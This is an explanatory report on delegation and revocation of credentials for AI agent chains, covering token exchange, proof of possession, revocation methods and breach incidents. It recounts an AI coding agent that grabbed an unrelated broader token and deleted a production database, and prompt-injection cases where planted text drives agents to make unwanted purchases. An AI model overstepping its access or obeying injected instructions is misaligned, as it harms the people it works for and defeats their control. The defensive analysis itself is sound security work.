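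## Tracing authority through a chain of agents: delegation tokens

A registry or a signed agent card can help a payment service identify the agent calling it. The service also needs to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. Delegation tokens carry this information along the chain of agents. The 2026 proposals mostly build on a method that *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defined for web services in general. Engineers often call it RFC 8693.

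### Three tokens for one chair

Suppose Nora wants an office chair and lets an orchestrator spend up to $200. The orchestrator finds a chair for $180 and tells a purchasing agent to buy it, and the purchasing agent calls a payment service. All three trust the same issuer, the login provider where Nora has her account.

At noon Nora signs in and approves the limit, and the issuer sends the orchestrator a grant token. Before calling the purchasing agent, the orchestrator sends the issuer the grant token and a token that proves its own identity, and names the purchasing agent as the intended recipient. The issuer checks both tokens and issues an order token for that call. The purchasing agent gets a payment token through the same kind of exchange.

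| Field | Grant token | Order token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nora | Nora | Nora |
| Actor | None yet | Orchestrator | Purchasing agent, with the orchestrator nested inside |
| Audience | Issuer | Purchasing agent | Payment service |
| Scope | Spend up to $200 | Buy an office chair for up to $200 | Pay $180 to one named seller |
| Expiry | 13:00 | 12:10 | 12:01 |

In the standard's format, the payment token looks like this, with the expiry time in seconds since 1970:

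```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "nora",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "pay:180-usd:seller-4471",
  "exp": 1796040060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and each "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier one. Another field, "may_act", can identify in advance who is allowed to become the actor. If the grant token lists the orchestrator there, the issuer can refuse to let anyone else exchange it.

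An agent can also request an exchange without proving its own identity. It then gets a token that names only Nora, so the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation rather than delegation.

The payment service checks the issuer's signature, the audience, the expiry time and whether the payment fits the scope. It can also check whether the purchasing agent is allowed to make payments. But Jones and colleagues require it to ignore the earlier actors listed in the nested entries when it decides whether to grant access, because those entries are "informational only". So even if an orchestrator is known to be compromised, the payment service shouldn't refuse a payment because a nested entry lists that orchestrator. The issuer has to stop giving the orchestrator tokens.

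The standard does not enforce Nora's budget either. A token can be exchanged repeatedly unless the issuer makes it single-use, so the orchestrator could exchange the grant token five times and order five purchases of $200 each. Every token would be within the limit, but Nora would be charged $1,000 in total. Either the issuer or the payment service has to keep a running total of her spending.

### A token copied from the purchasing agent

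Suppose a thief finds the payment token in the purchasing agent's logs and sends it from his own machine before 12:01. The payment service receives a token with a valid signature, Nora's name, the purchasing agent as actor and the correct audience. If the service accepts bearer tokens, the request passes its checks. The narrow scope protects Nora, because the thief can only pay $180 to the chair's seller. If the scope were "up to $200", with no named seller, he could pay himself.

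The order token lasts longer, but the payment service would reject it because the token's audience is the purchasing agent. The thief could instead try to exchange it. Jones and colleagues warn that if an issuer does not authenticate whoever requests an exchange, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for other tokens. If the issuer does authenticate requesters, the thief also needs the purchasing agent's credential.

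Proof of possession makes a copied token useless on its own. The best-known version for OAuth is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe. For the payment token it would work like this:

1. The purchasing agent creates a pair of keys. When it asks for the payment token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private one.
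2. The issuer ties the token to that public key.
3. With each request to the payment service, the agent sends a newly signed proof. The proof contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The payment service checks that the key that signed the proof is the one tied to the token, and that the other details match the request.

A thief who has only the token cannot make the proof. If he has also copied a proof, it works only briefly and for one address, and a service that remembers proof identifiers can reject a second use. The service can also require each proof to include a value it has just chosen, so that an intruder with brief access to the agent cannot make postdated proofs to use later.

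The proof covers a request's method and address but not its body, which would normally contain the amount and payee, so the encrypted connection has to protect those. DPoP also fails if the intruder can run code inside the purchasing agent and have it sign whatever he wants. Fett and colleagues treat this as out of scope, at least for browser applications, because they see no feasible defence at that level. If the private key were kept in hardware that never releases it, the intruder would at least have to stay on the machine. The Drift thieves were inside the supplier's cloud environment, so proof of possession would have helped only if the private keys, unlike the tokens, had been out of their reach.

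A token vault keeps the credential away from the agent, as a separate program might have done with METR's key. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the agent presents only a reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. As in METR's case, an intruder could still use the agent.

### An orchestrator hijacked by prompt injection

Suppose that while comparing chairs, the orchestrator reads a web page with planted text that leads it to order a $195 gift card from a different shop. The issuer exchanges the tokens as before. The payment service receives a valid proof of possession and a valid token that names Nora, the purchasing agent and the orchestrator. The token's fields are all accurate, but they don't record whether Nora wanted a gift card.

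Narrowing the scope limits the loss but does not reveal the hijacking. In the example, the orchestrator was the first to narrow the scope, from "spend up to $200" to "buy an office chair". A hijacked orchestrator can skip that step, which leaves Nora protected only by the limit she set herself. If she had approved only furniture from three named shops, the issuer could have refused a token for the gift card.

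RFC 8693 lets the issuer narrow a token's scope at each exchange but does not oblige it to. Two other token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, build narrowing into the token itself. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction without contacting the issuer, and nobody can remove a restriction that someone else added. Macaroons do this with a chain of keyed hashes:

s₀ = H(K, identifier), s₁ = H(s₀, c₁), s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

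Here K is the issuer's secret key, H is the hash function, and c₁ and c₂ are restrictions such as "office chairs only" and "at most $180". Each holder passes on all the restrictions but only the last value. Someone who receives s₂ can add a restriction by calculating s₃, but can't remove c₂, because that would require working backwards to s₁. The verifier recalculates the chain from K and then requires every restriction to hold. A verifier that has K could also forge tokens, which is why Biscuits use public-key signatures instead.

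With either format, a compromised purchasing agent that received a token for buying office chairs can't use it to buy a gift card. But the orchestrator that added this restriction still holds its own wider token, so narrowing a token only limits the agents further down the chain.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attack in which Unit 42's researchers built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent returned a news summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user seeing it. The Alliance recommends tokens that would make the research agent's own attempt to buy shares fail. But in the attack it describes, the financial assistant placed the order, so a narrower token for the research agent would not have stopped the purchase. The assistant would have needed its own token, limited to reading the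 news during that step.

Asking Nora again would catch the gift card. With CIBA, a method standardised by the OpenID Foundation, the agent sends its request directly to the login provider, which shows it on Nora's phone and issues a token only after she agrees. If the message includes the shop and the item, she can see that something is wrong. Otsuka and colleagues object that people cannot keep up with the number of approvals that agents would request. The objection is weaker for a single $195 purchase than for thousands of small ones, and the Alliance recommends human approval only for sensitive actions.

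### A stolen signing key

A thief with the issuer's signing key can write a token in Nora's name without involving her, the orchestrator or the purchasing agent. He can set the scope to $20,000, list the usual two agents as actors, and tie the token to a private key of his own. The payment service then receives a valid signature and a valid proof of possession. Narrowing doesn't limit him, since he can start from a token without restrictions.

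As in the Microsoft theft of 2023, the best evidence of a forged token would be that the issuer has no record of issuing it. The payment service could ask the issuer about each token before it pays. This works only if the issuer looks the token up in its records instead of just checking the signature again. One extra query adds little work to a payment, though the queries would add up for an agent that makes thousands of calls an hour.

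### Can anyone check the history?

The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can edit the list of actors after the token is issued, but the individual entries are not signed separately. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up on the OAuth mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), warns that someone with two or more genuine delegation tokens could combine their entries into a chain that never happened. The attacker would presumably have to get an issuer to accept the false history. This could happen when one company's issuer builds its token from another company's token.

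Several drafts submitted to the IETF are meant to fill this gap. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking the chain of actors over successive exchanges. Their June draft has six variants. The names of the first three suggest a choice between disclosing all the actors, some of them or only the current one, which might matter to a company that doesn't want outsiders to know which agents it uses. An April version, which the IETF (2026) hosts as a work in progress, is intended for systems including MCP and A2A. It also defines when the nested actors become authoritative, which they are not under RFC 8693.

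*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem. Several token formats can name an actor, but no common profile covers them all, and services have no standard way to announce support for the actor field. The draft would also have tokens classify the actor, so a payment service could presumably tell an AI agent from an ordinary program. Like the ANS drafts, it has no formal standing at the IETF.

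A fourth draft, AIMS, covers how agents prove their own identity. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and builds on SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying workloads. Before SPIFFE's reference software issues a certificate, it checks properties of the requesting program, such as its user account and the fingerprint of its software image. Another program on the same machine therefore can't just request the purchasing agent's certificate. AIMS adds signed proofs similar to DPoP's and credentials that tie each agent to an owner. As of April 2026, its security considerations section read "TODO Security". The payments company Block already runs the underlying combination of standards in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

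Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage that spring. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity for software and AI agents and took comments until 2 April. The paper names five areas to work on:

- authenticating agents
- authorising each action under "zero trust", which means trusting no request just because of where it comes from
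- preventing anyone from later denying what an agent did
- controlling prompt injection
- governance

It does not explain how to implement any of them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February to develop standards that work across different makers' products.

### Two gap analyses

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources, mostly from 2024 to 2026, and judged ten standards and policy documents on how they handle authentication, delegation, credential issuance and governance. They rated five of the ten "partial". The ratings are their own interpretation of the documents, and they tested no software.

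Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, combined reading with some testing. They assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority that someone delegated to it. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. From these they derive eight requirements:

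- every hop traces back to a person's grant
- each delegation can only narrow the scope
- a credential works only for the program it was issued to
- credentials are short-lived
- keys change automatically
- revocation reaches the verifiers promptly
- a tamper-evident log records every privileged action
- a system outside the model decides what to allow

The table sets the two analyses side by side for the standards most relevant to Nora's purchase.

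| Standard | Verdict of Otsuka and colleagues | Requirements fully met, according to Dantuluri and Sundi |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Partial | Short lifetimes; decisions outside the model |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Not rated separately | Tracing to a person; short lifetimes |
| SPIFFE | Available, but only for identity | Binding to a program; short lifetimes; key changes |
| DPoP | Not rated | Binding to a program |
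| Biscuits | Not rated | Tracing to a person; narrowing; decisions outside the model |
| MCP | Partial | Short lifetimes |
| A2A | Partial | Not rated |
| SAML, an older standard for browser logins | Fails | Not rated |

Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that no single standard meets all eight requirements. None of the nine standards they rate gets full marks for revocation or for the log, so even a company that used all nine would have more work to do on both.

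Dantuluri and Sundi give token exchange full marks for tracing, but Otsuka and colleagues write that no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth hop, which person authorised which agent to do what. The full marks seem generous because, although a token can list any number of actors, the payment service has to rely on the issuer for the list. Prasad and colleagues want to fix this weakness.

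Dantuluri and Sundi also rate the MCP specification inconsistently. They list it once among agent frameworks and once among standards. In one table it partly meets the requirements for key changes and revocation but not the one for the log, and in the other it partly meets the log requirement but not the other two.

They also looked at three popular toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three met any of the eight requirements. None is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add one themselves.

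### What the broker test proves

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hop and checks every call. The broker blocked all four threats and 11 direct attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when every agent shared one broad bearer token.

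The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 follows largely from the set-up, since the shared token permitted everything and the broker's tokens permitted only the sub-task. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on their finding that a sub-agent's reach under the broker stays the same however many tools the company adds. The 200,000 rejected tokens are also weak evidence, because random guesses have practically no chance of passing a modern signature check. The test could only have revealed a programming mistake.

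The claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks needs the most caution. A confused deputy uses authority it has, so a broker that compares each call with the grant can't detect the misuse. The broker presumably stopped the test attack because it requested something outside the grant. The same check would have allowed Nora's $195 gift card, which was under the $200 limit.

The researchers wrote both the broker and the attacks on it, and none of the tests used a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. Their threat model excludes stolen signing keys and thieves who can present the agent's own workload certificate. In their test, a stolen token worked for a thief who could present that certificate.

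### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone will not be enough. They identify five gaps, which concern verifying intent, tracing repeated delegation, the integrity of an agent's identity, oversight, and the resources needed to check everything. Their case for new foundations rests mainly on the intent and integrity gaps.

A login system for people can rely on a persistent body that nobody can copy, but an agent's operator can run one identity on hundreds of machines at once. The same model can also respond differently to the same request, and injected text can change its goal just after it passes a check. A valid credential and unaltered software therefore reveal little about what an agent will do next. The chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, a security vendor, similarly says "Identity is no longer enough" in Tom's Guide's *‘You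 cannot govern what you cannot see’*.

Otsuka and colleagues propose a confidence score as an alternative to credentials that are either valid or not. The score is based on comparing what an agent declares with what it does, and it changes as evidence accumulates. The payment service would then consider the orchestrator's score as well as its token. Banks already do something similar when they compare a card payment with the customer's habits. A score could expose an orchestrator that began buying gift cards every day. But it would probably miss the first purchase, because the orchestrator had behaved well until then and the price was normal.

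Budzyn and colleagues also consider traditional identity management unsuited to agents, because agents are short-lived and their behaviour changes. They propose identifiers recorded on a shared ledger, permissions that last for only one task, and signed messages that stay intact over several hops. Apart from the ledger, these are mostly short-lived credentials, narrow scopes and signatures, so the proposal departs less from traditional identity management than one would expect from their criticism of it.

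Cosgrove (2026) argues the opposite in the opinion piece *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, saying that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. There is a good case for this view. A fingerprint doesn't show what an employee will do next either, and a criminal can bribe or deceive an employee with a valid badge. Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. Companies have long handled the problem with spending limits, second signatures and separate duties, none of which require knowing what someone intends.

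Field evidence also suggests that many systems fail well before intent becomes the issue, and better foundations would not help operators who have left out the existing ones. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' study of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40 per cent offered their tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers that the researchers tested had at least one flaw in how they used OAuth.

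In September 2026, IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk* called it an open question whether recent incidents marked a new risk or an increase in a known one. Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University, told IT Brew that such different computing systems need "a very different lens on security". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute rejected the idea of rogue models and held the people who deploy models without adequate safeguards responsible.

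Existing standards, if people apply them, limit the damage from the theft of a purchasing agent's token quite well. They also limit what a hijacked orchestrator can spend, but they cannot reveal the hijacking. Whether something new is needed therefore depends on how much harm an agent can do with the permissions its work requires. An agent buying a chair can do at most $200 of harm. An agent that manages a company's servers or pays hundreds of suppliers might be unable to do its job with permissions narrow enough to be safe.

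How much computing and energy verification requires is also disputed. Otsuka and colleagues warn that verifying every interaction might consume too much energy, and note that nobody has measured the overhead at scale. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, so a billion decisions would take about 43 minutes of computing. But their figure covers a simple signature and a few comparisons, whereas the warning concerns much heavier methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs and attestation by specialized hardware. Checking narrow tokens is clearly fast enough to be practical, but it is less clear whether proving what software an agent runs would be practical at every call.

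Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, a system that tries to give the payment service some evidence of what Nora asked for. It derives the permitted steps from the user's request, so that a server can check whether a value such as the payee came from the task or from injected text. If Nora asked for an office chair, a payment to a gift card shop would fail this check. A vaguer request, such as "get whatever the office needs", would give the system much less to compare the payment with.

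## Credentials that expire or are revoked

Nora's payment token expires at 12:01, so anyone who copies it has little time to use it. But a system that rejects expired credentials also rejects ones that an honest owner forgot to renew. In 2018, with no attacker or AI agent involved, an expired certificate cut off mobile data for all of O2's customers in Britain.

### The O2 outage

At 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that the mobile operator O2 used to manage phones' connections as they moved around the network. The expiry made the software fail, and O2's 2G, 3G and 4G data services went down. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, says the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* puts the number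 of affected British subscribers at around 32 million, including customers of companies such as Giffgaff and Sky Mobile that resell O2's service.

The outage also disrupted London's transport timetable service and some NHS trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage*. SoftBank users in Japan also lost service. Ericsson traced the fault to two versions of its software, which customers in several countries used.

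O2 could not have renewed the certificate because it did not know about it. Ericsson had hardcoded it into the program and had not mentioned this to O2 as a risk. Ofcom considered O2's testing robust, although the tests were not designed to find this kind of error, and concluded that the company had not broken its obligations. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored data in stages to avoid overloading the network, which affected some calls and texts.

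### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent had trouble with one credential, found another and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, agree on the main facts. The second credential was a Railway token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database, and the deletion ran without a confirmation step. Railway later recovered the data.

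According to Crane, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. He wrote that it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which took about nine seconds. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* adds that the token came from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and said he did not know it could delete data.

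Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may not match what produced the action. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), includes no reply from either.

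Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but his company also acknowledged faults. Abdelwahab explains in the Railway blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users could undo dashboard deletions for 48 hours, while API deletions took effect immediately. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its page for creating them did not make clear which one to pick. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

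Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway also kept separate copies off site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. He and Cooper both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper stepping in.

If Crane's account is right, the mismatch should have ended the task, but the agent continued because it could reach a second credential with more rights than the job required. A token limited to the staging environment, which Railway offered, presumably could not have deleted the production volume.

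### How verifiers learn of a revocation

If the travel assistant's owner cancels the payment agent's token, the payment provider, which is the verifier here, can find out in several ways. It can ask the issuer about the token before each payment (an online check) or regularly download a signed list of cancelled credentials. The issuer can also send every verifier a message as soon as something changes, and the OpenID Foundation has a standard format for these messages. Alternatively, the issuer can make tokens so short-lived that cancelling them hardly matters.

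The delays and risks below follow from how the methods work.

| Method | How long a cancelled credential still works | What could stop honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Online check | Seconds, or as long as the verifier reuses an earlier answer | The issuer is down or out of reach |
| Revocation list | Until the verifier downloads a new list | The old list expires before a new one arrives |
| Short lifetime | Until the token expires | The issuer cannot renew tokens in time |
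| Pushed event | Usually seconds, but until expiry if the message goes missing | The issuer sends an event by mistake |

Short lifetimes make the issuer's reliability much more important. If a company's agents use one-hour tokens and renew them at evenly spaced times, a five-minute failure at the issuer stops about one agent in twelve. With five-minute tokens, the same failure stops all of them by the time it ends.

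Many systems combine a long-lived key with short-lived tokens, so revoking the key may not end access immediately. menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications* summarises guidance that Railway published after a breach in October 2026. When a customer disables a Google Cloud key, nobody can use it to get new tokens, but tokens already issued can work for up to another hour. The customer can cut off access immediately by disabling the whole service account, but this also stops every legitimate application that depends on it.

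A verifier that checks a credential only at login can also miss a later revocation. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026), a guide from the database company Prisma, describes a test in which a deleted password stopped working immediately. But sessions already open under that password continue, so a thief who is logged in stays logged in. Creating a new password doesn't cancel the old one either.

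Each exchange in a delegation chain can produce another token that somebody has to revoke. Under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, revoking one token may or may not also revoke those derived from it, depending on the deployment. If Nora withdrew the orchestrator's grant at 12:05, the purchasing agent's order token might still work until 12:10.

### How much a thief can do with a stolen token

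Suppose a thief's agent takes 30 actions a minute with a stolen token. It can take at most 30 actions times the number of minutes until the token expires or the verifier starts rejecting it, whichever comes first.

| Stolen token | Minutes of use | Most actions |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, never revoked | 60 | 1,800 |
| One hour, revoked after ten minutes, with online checks | 10 | 300 |
| One hour, revoked after ten minutes, with a list downloaded every 15 minutes | up to 25 | 750 |
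| Five minutes | 5 | 150 |

Revoking a five-minute token after ten minutes makes no difference, because the token has already expired. Even quick revocation of a one-hour token can still come too late. In Microsoft's fastest case, an agent took only five minutes to go from searching for a key to taking data.

The table assumes that the thief cannot get another token. But a thief who steals a refresh token can request a new five-minute access token 96 times in eight hours, enough for 14,400 actions. Cancelling the current access token barely slows the thief, so the issuer has to revoke both the access and refresh tokens, as Salesloft and Salesforce did with Drift's tokens.

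Some issuers replace the refresh token every time an application uses it. If a thief and the rightful agent both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the other has already used. The issuer can then tell that the token was copied, and it cancels the whole series. The rightful agent also loses access until a person signs in again, which might not happen until morning if the agent runs unattended overnight. The method fails to detect the theft if the rightful agent never uses its copy, because the issuer never receives the same token twice.

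Unused agents may be common. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the head of Token Security reports that the company found 65.4 per cent of agentic chatbots had never been used since their creation, although their credentials still worked. He also reports that 51 per cent of agentic chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Hard-coded keys often have no expiry date, so a thief who steals one can use it until somebody revokes it. Token Security sells products that manage AI agents' identities, so it has an interest in high figures.

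Short lifetimes also simplify the work after a breach. After an incident in summer 2026, Cypress, which makes tools for testing web applications, told customers that tokens generated for a single run of their build systems would expire on their own. Customers who had written a long-lived token into a repository's address had to replace it themselves.

### Replacing credentials without missing one

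To replace a stolen credential, Datta recommends creating a new one, moving every application to it and only then deleting the old one. This avoids an outage, but the stolen credential keeps working in the meantime. If someone is actively misusing a key, Datta advises revoking it immediately, even if the application briefly stops.

Replacing many credentials one after another also risks leaving attackers with access through old ones that still work. In late February 2026 attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but some of the old ones still worked, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner. The team removed it within hours, but the attackers published more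 malicious software three days later.

Mondoo's security advisory *CVE 2026 33634* notes that replacing the credentials took a few days and did not cancel all the old ones at once. During that time, an attacker with a working old token could have read the new secrets as the team created them, though this explanation is unconfirmed. Cancelling every old credential before issuing new ones would prevent this but cause an outage.

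Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malware from the TanStack attack reached the software company on 11 May. Staff replaced the credentials they believed it had exposed, but missed one. Three days later an intruder used that credential to start copying the company's code, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay.

After confirming the intrusion on 16 May, Grafana Labs took about three and a half hours to suspend all its GitHub applications, whether or not it had evidence against them. It then froze non-critical code changes for eight days. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 applications, and reversed changes made through accounts linked to the intruder. Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to users.

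### Repairing what revocation leaves behind

An intruder may no longer need a stolen credential by the time someone revokes it. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a breach at Railway in which an attacker obtained a credential from a build server at 07:28 on 20 October 2026. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the theft. By then the attacker had copied Railway's source code.

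The attacker used the code to find a misconfigured identity setting in Railway's deployment system, then reached a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' stored secrets. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the attacker decrypted secrets from up to 100,000 workspaces. Railway removed the intruder on 21 October and later cancelled every user session and token on its own platform, but this did not cancel the keys that other companies had issued to its customers.

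The US$740,000 in the headline is Railway's estimate of the unauthorised use of those keys. Revoking the keys stopped further charges but did not cancel the existing bills. Amazon and Google began giving refunds, while OpenRouter enforced a no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover losses that providers did not refund.

An intruder may also have planted new credentials, as Storm-0940 did. According to guidance summarised by menow.fr, customers should therefore search their cloud logs for unfamiliar resources, keys and accounts, and for changed permissions. An unfamiliar IP address is a reason to investigate but not proof of an intrusion, because legitimate services may share addresses.

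With agents, somebody also has to trace what they did with the false information. Suppose a thief uses the travel assistant's token for ten minutes to make five payments and save a note in the assistant's memory that a fraudulent seller is approved. The owner then revokes the token, but the next day the assistant, using a new, valid token, reads the note and pays the seller again. Meanwhile, a budgeting agent has treated the five payments as normal spending and raised next month's travel limit.

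Repair in this example would involve more than replacing the token:

1. Pause the assistant and every agent that has acted on its messages since the theft.
2. List everything done under the stolen token, and cancel or dispute the payments.
3. Find any credentials the thief could have read or created, and revoke those too.
4. Remove the false note from memory and check for copies elsewhere.
5. Recalculate the travel limit and other decisions that relied on the false records.
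6. Restart the agents with new credentials.

Steps 2 and 5 need a log that links each action to the credential and earlier messages it relied on. Without one, the owner would have to review everything since the theft, much as Grafana Labs did with its code.

Restoring an old copy of the memory would be simpler, but it would also erase genuine entries made after the copy. The copy must date from before the theft. Datta notes that Prisma keeps database backups for seven days on its cheaper paid plans and thirty days on its business plan. If an owner with seven days of backups discovered a false note ten days after it was written, every backup would contain it.

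### Limits that apply before anyone notices

A spending cap limits a thief's use of a stolen key even if the owner never notices the theft. Datta cites a developer on Reddit who said that a $50 cap contained unexpected use of his key after the Railway breach. This is a single second-hand report. Arithmetic supports the cap better, since a thief would need to exhaust 14,800 keys capped at $50 to spend $740,000. But the cap has to apply to the whole account, or a thief who can create new keys gets a new allowance with each one. Once the thief reaches the cap, the legitimate agent also has to stop.

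Automatic halts on unusual activity can stop an intruder sooner than a person could, but they can also stop legitimate work. Moore and Over's *Incident Report* describes how a new anti-fraud rule at Railway wrongly shut down customers' programs, including databases, on 11 February 2026. The incident affected about 3 per cent of the company's fleet. Even rare false alarms can be a problem. If a rule wrongly stops each agent once in 1,000 days, a company with 1,000 agents will have one wrongful stop a day on average.

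Halting can also delay repairs. During the October breach, Railway stopped all builds twice, and the second time it took more than 39 hours to restore them for every customer. It also paused deployments, which an application on Railway needs before it can use a replacement key. A customer who revoked a leaked key during the pause may therefore have had a broken application until deployments resumed.

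For irreversible actions, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as an approval by text message. That would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, unless he had approved the request without noticing which volume it named. As with Nora's purchases, confirmation works best if requests are rare.

Railway's 48-hour delay depends less on someone paying attention at the right moment, because the owner can cancel the deletion after noticing that the database is gone. A payment service could similarly hold large payments to new sellers for a day. A delay cannot help with stolen data, since nobody can recall a copy. PocketOS's recovery came from Railway's backups, not the delay, but it is still good evidence for keeping a way to undo an agent's actions.

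Most of the evidence for all these limits comes from single incidents, where nobody can observe what would have happened without the limits. Xie and colleagues did run controlled tests of their method for tracing claims between agents, but they used false statements, not stolen credentials.

### When a check gets no answer

If the payment provider cannot reach the token's issuer, it can refuse the payment (fail closed) or accept it without the check (fail open). Failing closed extends the issuer's outage to everyone who depends on the issuer. Failing open lets a thief use a revoked token and gives him a reason to cause the outage. Web browsers have often failed open when an online certificate check got no answer, so an attacker who could block the check could keep using a revoked certificate.

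Whether a verifier accepts a credential that may be bad should depend on what the agent is about to do. Let p be the probability that the credential is bad, L the loss if the verifier wrongly accepts it, and C the cost of refusing an honest request. Accepting is worthwhile when pL is less than C. If p is one in 10,000, a payment of 280 euros carries an expected loss of under 3 cents, and refusing it could make a traveler miss her flight. Deleting a database worth 5 million euros carries an expected loss of 500 euros, and waiting an hour to delete it usually costs almost nothing.

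This calculation fails if the thief caused the outage, because p is then much higher for his requests. He could also repeat the small payment. At 30 payments a minute, ten minutes without a check would cost 84,000 euros. A provider that keeps paying during an outage therefore needs a cap on the total.

A verifier can also rely on its last good answer for a limited time, which helps only if the outage ends before that time runs out. Khanduri and De Arkland write in *Incident Report* that on 19 May 2026 an incorrect suspension of Railway's production account at Google Cloud cut off everything Railway ran there. Programs that Railway hosted elsewhere depended on saved network routes and failed too when those routes expired. The whole outage lasted about eight hours. Longer-lived routes might have kept those programs running, though perhaps with some traffic going to the wrong place.

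Expiry by itself is usually weaker evidence of danger than revocation. If Ericsson's software had issued warnings and kept running for a week after its certificate expired, engineers might have replaced the certificate without an outage. The added risk would probably have been small, since nothing in Ofcom's account suggests that anyone had stolen a key. Software should not give a revoked credential any grace period, because the owner may have revoked it after a theft.

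An agent whose credential fails should stop and report the problem instead of looking for another credential. Telling it to do so may not be enough. By its own account, the PocketOS agent already had a rule against destructive commands that nobody had requested. Operators can make agents stop more reliably by keeping other credentials where the agents cannot reach them.
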